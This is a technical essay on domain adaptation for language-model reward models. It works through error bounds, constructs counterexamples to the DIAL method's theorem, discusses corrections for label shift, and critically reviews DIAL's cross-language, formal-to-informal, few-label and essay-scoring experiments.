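3. In the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\epsilon_S(g) + \epsilon_S(g^*)$.

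Adding these up gives the bound. Only $g^*$ links the source labels to the target labels. If no predictor does well on both, the target error can be large even when the first two terms are zero.

The bound's numerical value is rarely useful, especially for preferences. Suppose the labels are so noisy that no predictor gets below an error of 0.2 in either domain. Then $\epsilon^*$ is at least 0.4, the source error is at least 0.2, and the right-hand side is at least 0.6 even with perfect invariance and identical preferences, which is higher than the 0.5 error of a coin flip. The bound is still useful for separating the terms that training can reduce from those it can't.

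To see why training can't deliberately reduce $\epsilon^*$, imagine two communities that write exactly the same Korean texts but have opposite preferences. An engineer with English labels and unlabelled Korean text would have the same data in both cases and would train the same reward model. If that model scores one response in a pair higher by $d$, it disagrees with the first community with probability $\sigma(-d)$ and with the second with probability $\sigma(d)$, which sum to 1. So the model is no better than chance in at least one community. This holds for every method that uses no target labels, not only for invariance. If the communities disagreed about only a tenth of the pairs, the same reasoning would apply to that tenth.

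Adaptation therefore requires some assumption about the target labels. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Lu and colleagues analysed which assumptions it needs. Two of them are a small distance between the unlabelled distributions and the existence of one classifier with a low error on both domains, which are the last two terms of the bound. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner showed that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, so such data provably help when the right assumptions hold.

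### How matching can destroy a shared rule

$\epsilon^*$ depends on the features, which change during training, so a developer can't ignore it even if they believe that English and Korean readers share their standards. Zhao and colleagues built a small example in which $\epsilon^*$ goes from the best possible value to the worst.

Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and 0, and those above $-0.5$ are good. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are good. The rule that an input is good if it lies between $-0.5$ and 1.5 fits both domains perfectly, so $\epsilon^*$ is zero at this stage.

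Now let the network add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every distance in the previous section is exactly zero. But good source inputs now lie above 0.5 and good target inputs lie below it. Whatever a predictor says about a point, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Hence for every predictor

$$\epsilon_S(g) + \epsilon_T(g) = 1.$$

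A predictor that fits the source data perfectly gets every target example wrong, and its error on the target grows as its fit to the source improves.

A different map would have worked. Suppose the network still adds 1 to source inputs but sends each target input $x$ to $2 - x$. The target features are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they still match the source features perfectly, but now the good target inputs lie above 0.5, as in the source. The source error is just as low as before, and the target error is now zero. Both maps have the same training loss, so minimizing it does not favor the one that works.

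The bound accounts for this correctly. Before any mapping, the domains don't overlap, and with intervals as predictors the middle term is 1 and $\epsilon^*$ is 0. After the harmful map, the middle term is 0 and $\epsilon^*$ is 1. Training left the total unchanged because it lowered the middle term, which could be measured, by as much as it raised $\epsilon^*$, which couldn't.

One rule labels the inputs of both domains, so this is an example of covariate shift, which researchers often regard as the safe case. But Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, point out that a feature map need not preserve the common rule. The harmful map sends the source input $-0.25$, which is good, and the target input 1.75, which is bad, to the same point, 0.75. Luo and Ren's further claim that only a one-to-one map preserves the rule is too strict. The map that works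 also merges inputs, but it does no damage because it merges good inputs with good ones. A one-to-one map also could not make these domains match, because it would keep different inputs apart. If no text occurs in both English and Korean, exact invariance always means giving English and Korean texts the same features, and whether preferences transfer depends on which texts the network merges.

In place of $\epsilon^*$, Zhao and colleagues propose a term that describes the disagreement directly. Let $f_S(h)$ be the probability that a source response with features $h$ is good, and $f_T(h)$ the same for the target. Their upper bound is

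$$\epsilon_T(g) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(g) + d(P_S, P_T) + \min\big\{\mathbb E_S|f_S - f_T|,\; \mathbb E_T|f_S - f_T|\big\},$$

where $d$ is again a distance that needs no labels. The last term is the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules, on whichever domain makes it smaller. In the example it is 0 for the map that works and 1 for the map that doesn't. Unlike $\epsilon^*$, it doesn't depend on the set of predictors, and it has a plain meaning: it is the error that one domain's best rule would make in the other. The idea is older than this particular bound. Lecture slides by Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, give a similar one, with the same kind of labelling term, and credit it to Ben-David's papers. Estimating the term takes target labels, so it is no easier to check than $\epsilon^*$.

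A real network will not necessarily learn the harmful map, because training starts from a pretrained language model. If that model already puts most good Korean answers nearer to good English ones than to bad ones, closing the remaining gap will probably bring the right answers together. If it puts them nearer to the bad ones, the same gradient is likely to make things worse. The theory does not establish which arrangement a pretrained model starts with, so this has to be tested by experiment.

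### DIAL's theorem and its gap

Wu and Choudhury give a guarantee for DIAL that has no third term at all. They assume a true reward function $f$, which decides which response in each pair wins, and define the error of a reward model $r$ in a domain $\mathcal D$ as

$$\epsilon_{\mathcal D}(r,f) = \mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{loss}}) - r(x,y_{\text{win}})\big)\big].$$

Their Theorem 1 states that if $r$ is $K$-Lipschitz, meaning that its score changes by at most $K$ times the distance between two inputs, then

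$$\epsilon_T(r,f) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(r,f) + 2K \cdot \tfrac14 \cdot W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T).$$

The factor $\tfrac14$ is the maximum slope of $\sigma$, and $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the distributions of single prompt-response pairs. Wu and Choudhury match the two terms on the right to DIAL's two losses and conclude that minimising their sum bounds the target error.

As written, $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are distributions of texts, so the distance between them is fixed by the two datasets. DIAL can't reduce it, because training changes the features, not the texts. The domain loss can appear in the theorem only if $W_1$ is the distance between feature distributions. But then $f$ has to be a function of the features, so two responses with the same vector must have the same true reward even if one is English and the other Korean. Assuming that a common $f$ exists is therefore another form of the missing premise.

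Without it, the theorem would fail when the two domains have reversed preferences. Let each domain have one prompt with two responses, one at feature $+1$ and one at $-1$, and let $r = 3h$, so $K = 3$. In the source, the response at $+1$ is preferred, and the error is $\sigma(-3-3) = 0.002$. In the target, the response at $-1$ is preferred, and the error is $\sigma(3+3) = 0.998$. The feature distributions are identical, so $W_1 = 0$, and the theorem would limit the target error to 0.002. The two errors sum to 1 for every $r$, so no other reward function has a lower total error.

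The theorem can fail even when a single $f$ exists, as Wu and Choudhury assume and this example violates. If both target responses move up by 0.01, the winner is at $-0.99$ and the loser at 1.01. All four points are now different, so a single $f$ can be high at 1 and $-0.99$ and low at $-1$ and 1.01. The distance $W_1$ is 0.01, so the theorem puts the target error below 0.02, but the actual error is still 0.998. The true reward jumps between neighbouring points, which the theorem's assumptions allow because only $r$ has to change gradually. The counterexample also applies if the theorem is read as one about texts, because this $f$ could equally be a function of the inputs.

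Requiring $f$ to change gradually as well doesn't guarantee transfer either, because the domains can still pair their responses differently. In the previous section's example, the good responses are at 1 and 3 and the bad ones are at 0 and 2. The source pairs them as (1, 0) and (3, 2), and the target pairs them as (1, 2) and (3, 0). If the true reward is 6 for good responses and 0 for bad ones, and $r = 6h$, then $f$ changes no faster than $r$ does. The error is 0.002 in the source and 0.5 in the target, even though $W_1$ is zero.

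The proof goes wrong where it turns an average over pairs into an average over single responses. It defines $h_r(x,y)$ as the expected disagreement for a given response (unrelated to the feature vector $h$), then applies the Kantorovich-Rubinstein formula, which limits how far the average of one function can differ between two distributions. But $h_r$ averages over the responses that $y$ competes with, which depend on the domain, so the source and target can have different functions $h_r$. In the last example, the response at 1 has an expected error of 0.002 in the source, where it competes with 0, and 0.998 in the target, where it competes with 2. The proof uses the same symbol for both functions and treats them as one.

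The proof also writes the disagreement as $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, without marking which response was preferred. If $y$ and $y'$ are interchangeable, the average of this expression is 0.5 for every reward model, since $\sigma(d) + \sigma(-d) = 1$. The information about preferences is entirely in the order of the two responses, which $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ don't contain.

Shen and colleagues, whose method DIAL adapts, did keep the missing term. Their Lemma 1 has the same form as DIAL's theorem, with the same $2K W_1$ before the factor for $\sigma$, but it compares two predictors that are both $K$-Lipschitz. Neither of them has to be the truth. When they turn to the actual error in their Theorem 1, they get

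$$\epsilon_T(g) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(g) + 2K\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T) + \epsilon^*.$$

They too assume one labelling rule for both domains, but the proof works without it, because $\epsilon^*$ measures the best predictor's error against each domain's own labels. When the labels are reversed between domains, $\epsilon^*$ is 1, so the bound still holds but doesn't rule out any error rate.

Simply adding $\epsilon^*$ to DIAL's theorem wouldn't be enough. In the example with four responses, using $f$ itself as the reward model gives an error of 0.002 in each domain, so the ideal joint error is only about 0.005, far too small to explain a target error of 0.5. A correct version has to compare whole pairs. If $\nu_S$ and $\nu_T$ are the distributions of the losing and winning features together, and the distance between two pairs is the sum of the distances between their losers and between their winners,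 then

$$\epsilon_T(r,f) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(r,f) + \tfrac{K}{4}\,W_1(\nu_S,\nu_T).$$

This follows from the slope of $\sigma$, but computing $\nu_T$ requires knowing which response won in each target pair. Matching unordered pairs instead needs no labels, but it leaves $\epsilon^*$ in the bound. A critic could match unordered pairs if it read both responses to a prompt together. DIAL's critic reads one response at a time, so it can't detect whether responses are paired differently in the target.

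The bound contains the product $K \cdot W_1$, but DIAL's domain loss contains only $W_1$. If the network halves all its features and the head doubles its weights, the scores and the product stay the same, but the domain loss falls by half. So a falling domain loss is weak evidence that the bound has improved, unless something in the network fixes the scale of the features.

Wu and Choudhury acknowledge as a limitation that a reward model might learn a shortcut that aligns the embeddings and does well on the source without transferring the concept. They describe a toy task of picking the odd item out where this could happen. The theorem would rule out such cases if it were correct.

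### When the share of good answers differs

The failures described so far depend on the network matching the wrong responses with each other. But if the domains have different proportions of good answers, matching the features perfectly always causes errors, no matter which responses the network merges.

Suppose half of the source answers are good and 90% of the target answers are. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any predictor that uses them labels the same share $s$ of answers good in both. Its error rate is then at least $|s - 0.5|$ in the source and at least $|0.9 - s|$ in the target. These bounds add up to at least 0.4 for any $s$, so a predictor that is perfect on the source has a target error of at least 0.4.

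Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind. With $d_{\text{JS}}$ for the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, this time measured in bits so that its maximum is 1, it reads

$$\epsilon_S(g) + \epsilon_T(g) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(d_{\text{JS}}(P_S(q), P_T(q)) - d_{\text{JS}}(P_S(h), P_T(h))\Big)^2,$$

as long as the first distance is at least as large as the second. The proof goes from the true source labels to the predicted source labels, from there to the predicted target labels, and from there to the true target labels. The first and last steps are no longer than the square roots of the two errors. The middle step is no longer than the distance between the features, because predictions computed from the features can't differ more between the domains than the features do. If the middle step is short and the label distributions are far apart, the errors have to make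 up the difference.

For shares of 50% and 90%, the divergence between the label distributions is 0.147, so with matched features the theorem gives a minimum of 0.07 for the sum of the source and target errors, compared with 0.4 from the counting argument. The theorem's minimum is so much lower because it uses the square root of the error as an upper limit on the distance between predictions and labels in each domain, and this limit is very loose. For example, a predictor that calls 70% of the source answers good when 50% are can have an error of 0.2. The square root of that is 0.45, but the actual distance is 0.17. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not necessarily the tightest. In their counterexample, half the inputs in each domain are good, so the bound is 0, although the errors sum to 1.

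The counting argument also extends to features that don't match perfectly. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the shares of source and target features in any region of the feature space. The share of answers that a predictor labels good can differ between the domains by at most this distance, so its error rates in the two domains sum to at least 0.4 minus the distance. Zero error in both domains therefore requires a distance of at least 0.4. Pushing the domains closer than that makes some error unavoidable, which fits what Zhao and colleagues saw on images of digits, where target accuracy rose quickly and then slowly fell as domain-adversarial training continued.

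### When pairs avoid the problem

The lower bound is about labelling single responses, but a reward model ranks pairs. If the label is "won its comparison" instead of "good", exactly half the responses in each domain have it, because each pair has one winner, so the lower bound is zero. This applies when the unlabelled target data contain both responses of each pair, as in a set of forum questions with two translated replies each.

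Rankings can also stay correct when quality really differs between the domains. Suppose the target responses are better on average and the network scores them accurately. If each target score is then replaced with the source score of the same rank, so that the median target score becomes the median source score, for example, the two score distributions match exactly. As long as no scores are tied, every pair keeps its order. The scores can no longer be used to compare quality across domains, but a test of ranking accuracy wouldn't show this. Invariance therefore doesn't force ranking errors here, but it doesn't prevent them either, because the domain loss doesn't require the network to preserve the order.

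Reinforcement learning can remove this protection. In one experiment, Wu and Choudhury use DIAL to keep a reward model up to date while it trains a chatbot. After each round, they sample one response per prompt from the current chatbot, treat these responses as an unlabelled target domain, and adapt the reward model to them. The prompts are questions that the chatbot should either answer or refuse, so each response is either right or wrong. The source data contain equal numbers of preferred and rejected responses, but the chatbot's training is meant to raise the share of right responses in the target.

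Suppose that 90 of 100 sampled responses are right, that the reward model separates the source data perfectly, and that the features match exactly. Then 50 of the 100 responses have features from the region of rejected source responses, and at least 40 of those 50 are right. The reward model can't separate them from the wrong responses in the same region. The average score of the chatbot's responses must also equal that of the source data in every round, so it can't show any improvement. Wu and Choudhury nevertheless report that the chatbot improved faster with DIAL than with a fixed reward model, possibly because the match was far from exact, since the domain loss has a weight of only 0.01 in their general settings. Whatever the reason, the experiment doesn't support matching the features more closely.

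### Correcting for different shares

If the target has more good answers than the source, one remedy is to give the good source answers more weight before comparing the domains. Tachet des Combes and colleagues base this on generalised label shift, the class-conditional invariance of the previous section. Each label $q$ gets the weight

$$w_q = \frac{P_T(q)}{P_S(q)},$$

which is $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ for good answers and $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ for bad ones. If good answers have the same features in both domains, and bad answers do too, then the weighted source features have exactly the distribution of the target features. So the critic or domain classifier should compare the target with the weighted source. This removes the conflict between invariance and different shares.

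The weights seem to need target labels, but Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate them without any. Suppose a classifier on the source is right about 80% of the good answers and 80% of the bad ones. With equal shares, it correctly calls 40% of all source answers good and wrongly calls another 10% good. If 90% of the target answers are good and the classifier makes the same mistakes there, it will call $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of them good and 26% bad. An engineer can observe the 74% and solve for the weights:

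$$0.4\,w_{\text{good}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{bad}} = 0.74, \qquad 0.1\,w_{\text{good}} + 0.4\,w_{\text{bad}} = 0.26.$$

The solution gives the correct weights, 1.8 and 0.2. The weaker the classifier, the more sensitive the estimate is to errors in the observed share. If that share is off by one percentage point, the weight for good answers is off by 0.03 when the classifier is 80% accurate and by 0.2 when it is 55% accurate. Reward models are often closer to 55%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore look for the non-negative weights with the right total that come closest to satisfying the equations, rather than an exact solution.

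The method relies on the classifier making the same mistakes in both domains, which follows from generalised label shift but can't be checked without target labels. Suppose the features of Korean answers are reversed. The classifier labels only $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 26\%$ of the target answers good, and the same equations give weights of 0.2 for good answers and 1.8 for bad ones. The engineer would conclude that only a tenth of the Korean answers are good. The weighted source would match the target perfectly, but the reward model would still reverse every preference.

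The theory rules this out with a further assumption. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching the weighted distributions is enough if the feature space divides into two regions, one containing the good answers of both domains and the other containing the bad answers of both. They grant that this assumption may seem strong, and defend it by saying that a perfect predictor exists exactly when such regions do. That is true, but it means assuming an ideal joint error of zero. In return, they can guarantee that, under generalised label shift, the source and target errors of any predictor sum to at most twice its worst error rate on either label in the source. For the classifier above, this bound is 0.4, which equals the sum of its 0.2 errors in the two domains.

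Another remedy is to align each label separately, good answers with good and bad with bad. Luo and Ren show that when the shares of labels differ between domains, features that distinguish the labels can't be both marginally and class-conditionally invariant. With two labels, this is because each domain's overall feature distribution is a mixture of the good and bad distributions, and mixtures in different proportions coincide only if those two distributions are equal. Luo and Ren also show that no feature map can correct for the difference in label shares by itself, since changing the features doesn't change how many answers are good. Alignment by label together with the right weights does suffice, because the weighted source error of any predictor then equals its target error.

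Without target labels, aligning features by label requires predicted labels. Conditional domain adversarial networks (CDAN) multiply the features by the predicted label probabilities and give the result to the domain classifier, so that it compares answers predicted to be good in one domain with answers predicted to be good in the other. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended the lower bound to this design, so CDAN alone doesn't avoid the error that arises when the domains have different shares of good and bad answers. It also needs the target predictions to be mostly right from the start. If they are mostly wrong, training aligns good source answers with bad target answers and provides no signal to correct the predictions.

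Both remedies fix the proportions, but they still assume that the network already places most target answers on the right side. A small number of target labels can roughly test that assumption. With 100 labelled pairs, the standard error of a reward model's accuracy is about 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect reversed preferences, or a drop from 65% accuracy on English to chance on Korean, but not to confirm a gain of two or three points. The same pairs can also be used to check whether accuracy starts to fall as the domain loss keeps improving, which can't be seen from the losses alone.

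## A reward model trained to be domain-invariant

Only experiments can show whether matching the features helps, because that depends on where the pretrained network initially places good and bad target answers. The main direct test for reward models is DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language), which Wu and Choudhury presented at an ICLR workshop in 2025. They tested it on transfer between languages, from formal to informal text, from ten labelled examples to a whole dataset, and from short arguments to full essays.

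### Architecture and training

DIAL starts from Gemma-2b, an open language model from Google with about two billion parameters. Wu and Choudhury replaced its output layer with two heads, which both take the vector of 2,048 numbers that the network computes for a prompt and response. The reward head is linear, with 2,048 weights. The critic head has two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units, and one output. It has about 560,000 weights in all, so it can detect differences between the domains that a linear head can't.

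They trained Gemma itself with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and adds to them the product of two thin trainable matrices. At their rank of 64, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix instead of 4.2 million.

In the English-to-Korean experiment, one training iteration runs as follows:

1. Draw four labelled English pairs and four unlabelled Korean examples, and compute the feature vector of each response together with its prompt.
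2. Freeze Gemma and update the critic three times, so that its average score on the English vectors rises relative to its average on the Korean ones. A gradient penalty with a weight of 1 keeps the critic's slope in check.
3. Freeze the critic and compute two losses. One is the preference loss on the English pairs, and the other is the critic's gap between the two languages, multiplied by 0.01.
4. Update the LoRA matrices to lower the sum of the two losses. Update the reward head to lower the preference loss, the only one that depends on it.

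After training, the critic is no longer needed, and the reward head scores Korean answers directly. The paper's pseudocode is only a sketch and adds the critic's loss and the domain loss into one total, where the two distance terms cancel. Anyone who reimplements DIAL therefore has to keep the updates separate, as in the paper's equations.

A domain weight of 0.01 looks small. Suppose the reward head's weight vector has length 1. The preference loss then pushes on the features of an undecided English pair with a gradient of size 0.5, leaving out the averaging over the batch, while a critic with a slope of 1 pushes on each Korean vector with a gradient of only 0.01. But the penalty weight of 1 is a tenth of the usual value, which lets the critic's slope grow well beyond 1. If $g$ is the distance between the average English vector and the average Korean one, a linear critic with slope $a$ maximises

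$$g\,a - (a-1)^2,$$

which peaks at $a = 1 + g/2$. For $g = 3$ the slope is 2.5, and for $g = 98$ it is 50, at which point the two pushes are equally strong. Distances of that order are possible between vectors with 2,048 entries, although three updates per iteration may not take the critic all the way to its peak. The strength of the alignment therefore depends on the scale of the features, which Wu and Choudhury don't report.

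### Baselines and overall results

Wu and Choudhury compared DIAL with the source-only model and two variants of that model. The first variant is also trained to predict the text of the preferred source responses, which helps it stay a competent language model, but it uses no target data. The second is also trained to predict the next token in target prompts and responses, so it uses the same unlabelled text as DIAL but isn't trained to match the domains. Wu and Choudhury also prompted the language model to choose between the responses itself, which did much worse than DIAL throughout.

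A reward model trained on target labels serves as an upper reference. The table gives the averages for each kind of transfer. The last column divides DIAL's gain over the source-only model by the target-label model's gain over the source-only model.

| Transfer | Source-only | With source text loss | With target text loss | DIAL | Target-label ceiling | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 0.621 | 0.609 | 0.617 | 0.661 | 0.659 | 105% |
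| Formal to informal English (accuracy) | 0.671 | 0.653 | 0.647 | 0.703 | 0.727 | 57% |
| Ten examples to full safety set (accuracy) | 0.845 | 0.748 | 0.733 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 49% |
| Argument fragments to essays (Pearson) | 0.516 | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.577 | 0.857 | 18% |
| Argument fragments to essays (Spearman) | 0.508 | 0.562 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.855 | 14% |

DIAL beats the source-only model in every row, but it closes anywhere from about a seventh of the gap to all of it. Most of that variation seems to come from how the source and target data are related.

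None of the baselines matches features across domains, so the results can't show whether a Wasserstein critic does better than a domain classifier, MMD or CORAL. Those methods came close to it in the earlier classification experiments, and some are much simpler.

The target text loss may also have given weak results partly because of how it was used. *GRAM* (2025) reports a large benefit from unlabelled text when the model is pretrained on it before fine-tuning instead of during it. A reward model pretrained on unlabelled data from the relevant domain reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 56.5% without this pretraining. The set-up differs from DIAL's, so the numbers aren't comparable, but they suggest that there are better ways to use unlabelled text without domain invariance than DIAL's baseline.

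### English to Korean, Thai and Chinese

The data come from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains Reddit questions with pairs of answers, one of which readers preferred. Wu and Choudhury used three forums, on legal advice, science, and simple explanations ("explain like I'm five"). Each had 13,000 to 20,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. They translated all the examples into the three languages with NLLB, an open translation system. The three forums and three languages give nine transfers.

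| Forum and language | Source-only | DIAL | Target-label ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice, Korean | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Legal advice, Thai | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Legal advice, Chinese | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Science, Korean | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Science, Thai | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Science, Chinese | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Explanations, Korean | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Explanations, Thai | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
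| Explanations, Chinese | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

DIAL comes within 0.01 of the ceiling in every case. The source-only model's distance below the ceiling predicts DIAL's gains better than the language does. DIAL gained 8 points where that distance was 9 points, and lost 1 where there was no gap. Wu and Choudhury attribute the smaller gains in Chinese to Gemma's pretraining data containing more Chinese. That fits the results on the science forum but not those on legal advice, where Chinese gained 7 points and Thai only 3.

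Differences of one or two points on a single test set are unreliable. Each number is an average over three random seeds, with standard errors of up to 4 points among the baselines, and a test set of 1,000 pairs adds a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The average gain of 4 points across the nine test sets is more reliable, though those sets are translations of only three sets of questions.

The near-perfect match with the ceiling is probably due to how Wu and Choudhury made the target data. They translated every split of the dataset, including the training split, and don't mention using different examples for the labelled English data and the unlabelled Korean data. So the unlabelled Korean texts appear to be translations of the same answers that the model sees with labels in English.

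Using translations as the target set removes most of the difficulties the theory predicts. Each English answer has a Korean counterpart, so the network can match the domains by giving every text the same features as its translation. Both sets also have the same proportions of preferred and rejected answers, paired in the same way. The Korean test labels are the votes of English-speaking Reddit users, so they can't show whether Korean readers would disagree. The experiment therefore assumes that people's preferences carry over between the languages and tests only whether the network can transfer them, on data where a correct match is sure to exist. An actual Korean legal forum would have different questions, about different laws, and its users might answer them differently.

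The translations also make the ceiling achievable without new annotation. Wu and Choudhury call it an oracle because it uses target labels, but anyone who can translate the unlabelled texts can also translate the labelled pairs and keep the English votes. An ordinary reward model trained on the translated pairs reaches 0.659, about the same as DIAL, without a critic. Training on the English and translated pairs together gives 0.679, and DIAL closes about 70% of the gap to that figure. In this experiment, translating the labelled data works at least as well as enforcing invariance. Any advantage of DIAL would have to appear in a language with plenty of text but no usable translation system, or on target questions that have no English counterpart.

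Even with labels, accuracy in the translated languages is low. The same architecture, trained and tested on the original English posts, averages 0.727 on the three forums, almost 7 points higher. Translation errors may have blurred the differences between answers, or Gemma-2b may understand English better. A larger multilingual model would probably reduce the second problem and leave DIAL less room to improve on the source-only model.

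### Formal to informal English

In this transfer, the target domain is the original posts from the same three forums, with their slang, misspellings and missing punctuation. To make a clean source domain, Wu and Choudhury had a larger model, Gemma-2-9b-it, rewrite the training posts in highly formal English. Each rewritten answer kept the votes readers had given the original.

| Forum | Source-only | DIAL | Target-label ceiling |
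|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Science | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Explanations | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

In Wu and Choudhury's table, the science forum gained least, while the explanation forum closed the smallest share of its gap, about 43%. Wu and Choudhury nevertheless state that the explanation forum gained least, and attribute this to its rewritten posts still being fairly informal.

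The test here is more realistic than the one on translations, because the votes belong to the exact texts that the model has to rank. The source labels are less reliable, because a reader may have preferred an answer for its joke or friendly tone, which the formal rewriting removes without changing the label. Some of the gap between the source-only model and the ceiling may therefore come from mislabelled source data, which matching the domains can't fix. This might be why DIAL closes a smaller share of the gap here than it does between languages, even though formal and informal English are much more alike than English and Korean.

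If a language model can turn informal posts into formal ones, it can also make each new answer formal before the source-only model scores it. Wu and Choudhury did not test this simple alternative or its equivalent for Korean, which would be to translate answers into English before scoring them.

### Ten labelled examples

Wu and Choudhury translated CValues, a Chinese dataset of safe and unsafe chatbot responses, into English. They used ten randomly drawn labelled examples as the source and 130,000 unlabelled examples as the target, and tested on another 7,500. They ran the experiment with three different draws of the ten source examples.

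Source and target have the same distribution here, so the two assumptions that can fail elsewhere hold by design. People judge answers in both by the same standard, and the proportions of good and bad answers are the same. But ten pairs cover only a small part of the feature space, so a model trained only on the source can separate them in many ways, most of which fit the rest of the data badly.

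Matching the domains narrows the choice of boundary. If the safe responses form one cluster in feature space and the unsafe ones form another, the domain loss pulls the unlabelled responses towards the few labelled ones, and the unlabelled responses in the safe cluster are closest to a safe example. The boundary then falls in the empty space between the clusters instead of running through one of them. Wu and Choudhury illustrate this with a toy dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. The labelled points cover only part of each crescent, but with domain adaptation the boundary follows the gap between the crescents.

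| Draw | Source-only | DIAL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.820 | 0.852 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.862 | 0.965 | 0.103 |
| C | 0.852 | 0.943 | 0.091 |

The average error falls by about half, from 15.5% to 8.0%. The result depends a good deal on which ten examples are labelled, and for draw A the gain is smaller than DIAL's standard error of 0.042.

This result may not carry over well to ordinary preferences. A reward model trained on all the labels gets 99.9% of the CValues pairs right, while human labellers in other projects agree only about three-quarters of the time. Safe and unsafe responses in this dataset must therefore differ in some very regular way, which makes them likely to form the separate clusters the method depends on. On the Reddit forums, even a model trained on all the labels gets a quarter to a third of the pairs wrong, so good and bad answers probably overlap too much for ten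 examples to identify two clusters. Wu and Choudhury didn't test the ten-example set-up on those forums.

### From argument fragments to whole essays

The last transfer comes closest to the hope that people could label easy tasks and a reward model could then judge hard ones. The source data are human-rated fragments of student essays, such as a thesis, a piece of evidence or a rebuttal, each about 10 to 100 words long. The target data are whole essays of 200 to 600 words. Wu and Choudhury made 20,000 training examples by pairing fragments from neighbouring score levels. To test the reward model, they had it score 1,000 essays and correlated its scores with the human grades.

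They report two correlations. Pearson's measures how closely the scores and grades follow a straight line, and Spearman's uses only their order. DIAL's Pearson correlation is 0.577, against 0.567 for both variants of the source-only model. The standard deviations over three seeds are 0.011 for DIAL and about 0.02 for the others, so the lead of 0.01 could easily be chance. DIAL's Spearman correlation is 0.556, slightly below the other two at 0.562 and 0.558. Spearman's correlation is more relevant here because a reward model's main purpose is to put responses in the right order.

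One of those two variants is trained without essays. It only learns to predict the text of good fragments while it learns to rank them, and this raises Spearman's correlation from 0.508 to 0.562. So this experiment gives no evidence that matching fragments to essays adds anything beyond what a simple regulariser achieves on source data alone.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why a regulariser helps. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels produced by much smaller models, then tested them on preference datasets that neither the large nor the small models had seen. They found that a model could do well on its own dataset and still transfer badly, and they suspect that fine-tuning replaces broadly useful features with ones specific to the source.

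Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the squared distance between the hidden vectors of the model being trained and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. Unlike DIAL, which changes the features to bring two domains together, ANCHOR keeps them near their starting point and needs no target text. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other training methods. It didn't always help, and in one transfer the large model was 2.6 points less accurate than the small model used to train it. Le and colleagues didn't test DIAL, so the two methods still haven't been compared directly.

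On essays, the score is 0.556, far below the ceiling of 0.855. Wu and Choudhury suggest that the tasks are too different for alignment to be easy. Another possible explanation is that the tasks have different standards. A rebuttal can be effective on its own in a badly organised essay, and the fragment ratings contain no information about how much organisation counts, which better alignment can't supply.

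The essay experiment is also the only one of the four in which people judged the source and the target separately. In the two Reddit experiments, one set of votes labels both domains, and in the safety experiment, both sets of labels come from one dataset. DIAL closes half the gap or more in those three experiments, but less than a fifth on essays. Because only one experiment used separate judgments, the length of the texts could equally explain the difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if DIAL's success depends on shared preferences.

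### The features and the data mix

To see what the network had learned, Wu and Choudhury projected its feature vectors onto a plane with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. In the plots for Korean legal advice, English and Korean texts start out in separate regions, and good and bad answers are mixed within each language. Training on English labels alone gradually separates good from bad English answers but leaves the Korean ones mixed. With DIAL, the English and Korean texts move closer together, and good Korean answers end up near good English ones.

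This is the behaviour that class-conditional invariance describes, but it can only be partial, because DIAL ranks only 68% of the Korean pairs correctly. A t-SNE plot can make clusters look cleaner than they are, and Wu and Choudhury don't give a numerical measure of invariance, such as the accuracy of a new classifier trained to tell the languages apart. The plots make the proposed mechanism plausible but don't show how much of the accuracy gain it explains.

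On the same transfer they varied the proportions of labelled English and unlabelled Korean examples within a fixed total. Accuracy peaked at about 60% English and 40% Korean. They had expected an optimum from a rough argument about sample sizes: the error on the source shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N_S}$, and the error in estimating the distance between the domains shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N_S} + 1/\sqrt{N_T}$. They don't work out where the optimum should lie, but if all the constants are equal and $s$ is the English share, the sum to minimise is proportional to

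$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-s}}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $s/(1-s) = 2^{2/3} \approx 1.59$, or $s \approx 0.61$. This closely matches the observed peak, but the match may well be luck. Nothing determines the constants, and in a space of 2,048 dimensions the known error bounds for estimating a Wasserstein distance shrink far more slowly than $1/\sqrt{N}$. The sum is also only 2% higher at an even split than at its minimum, so the exact mix shouldn't matter much.

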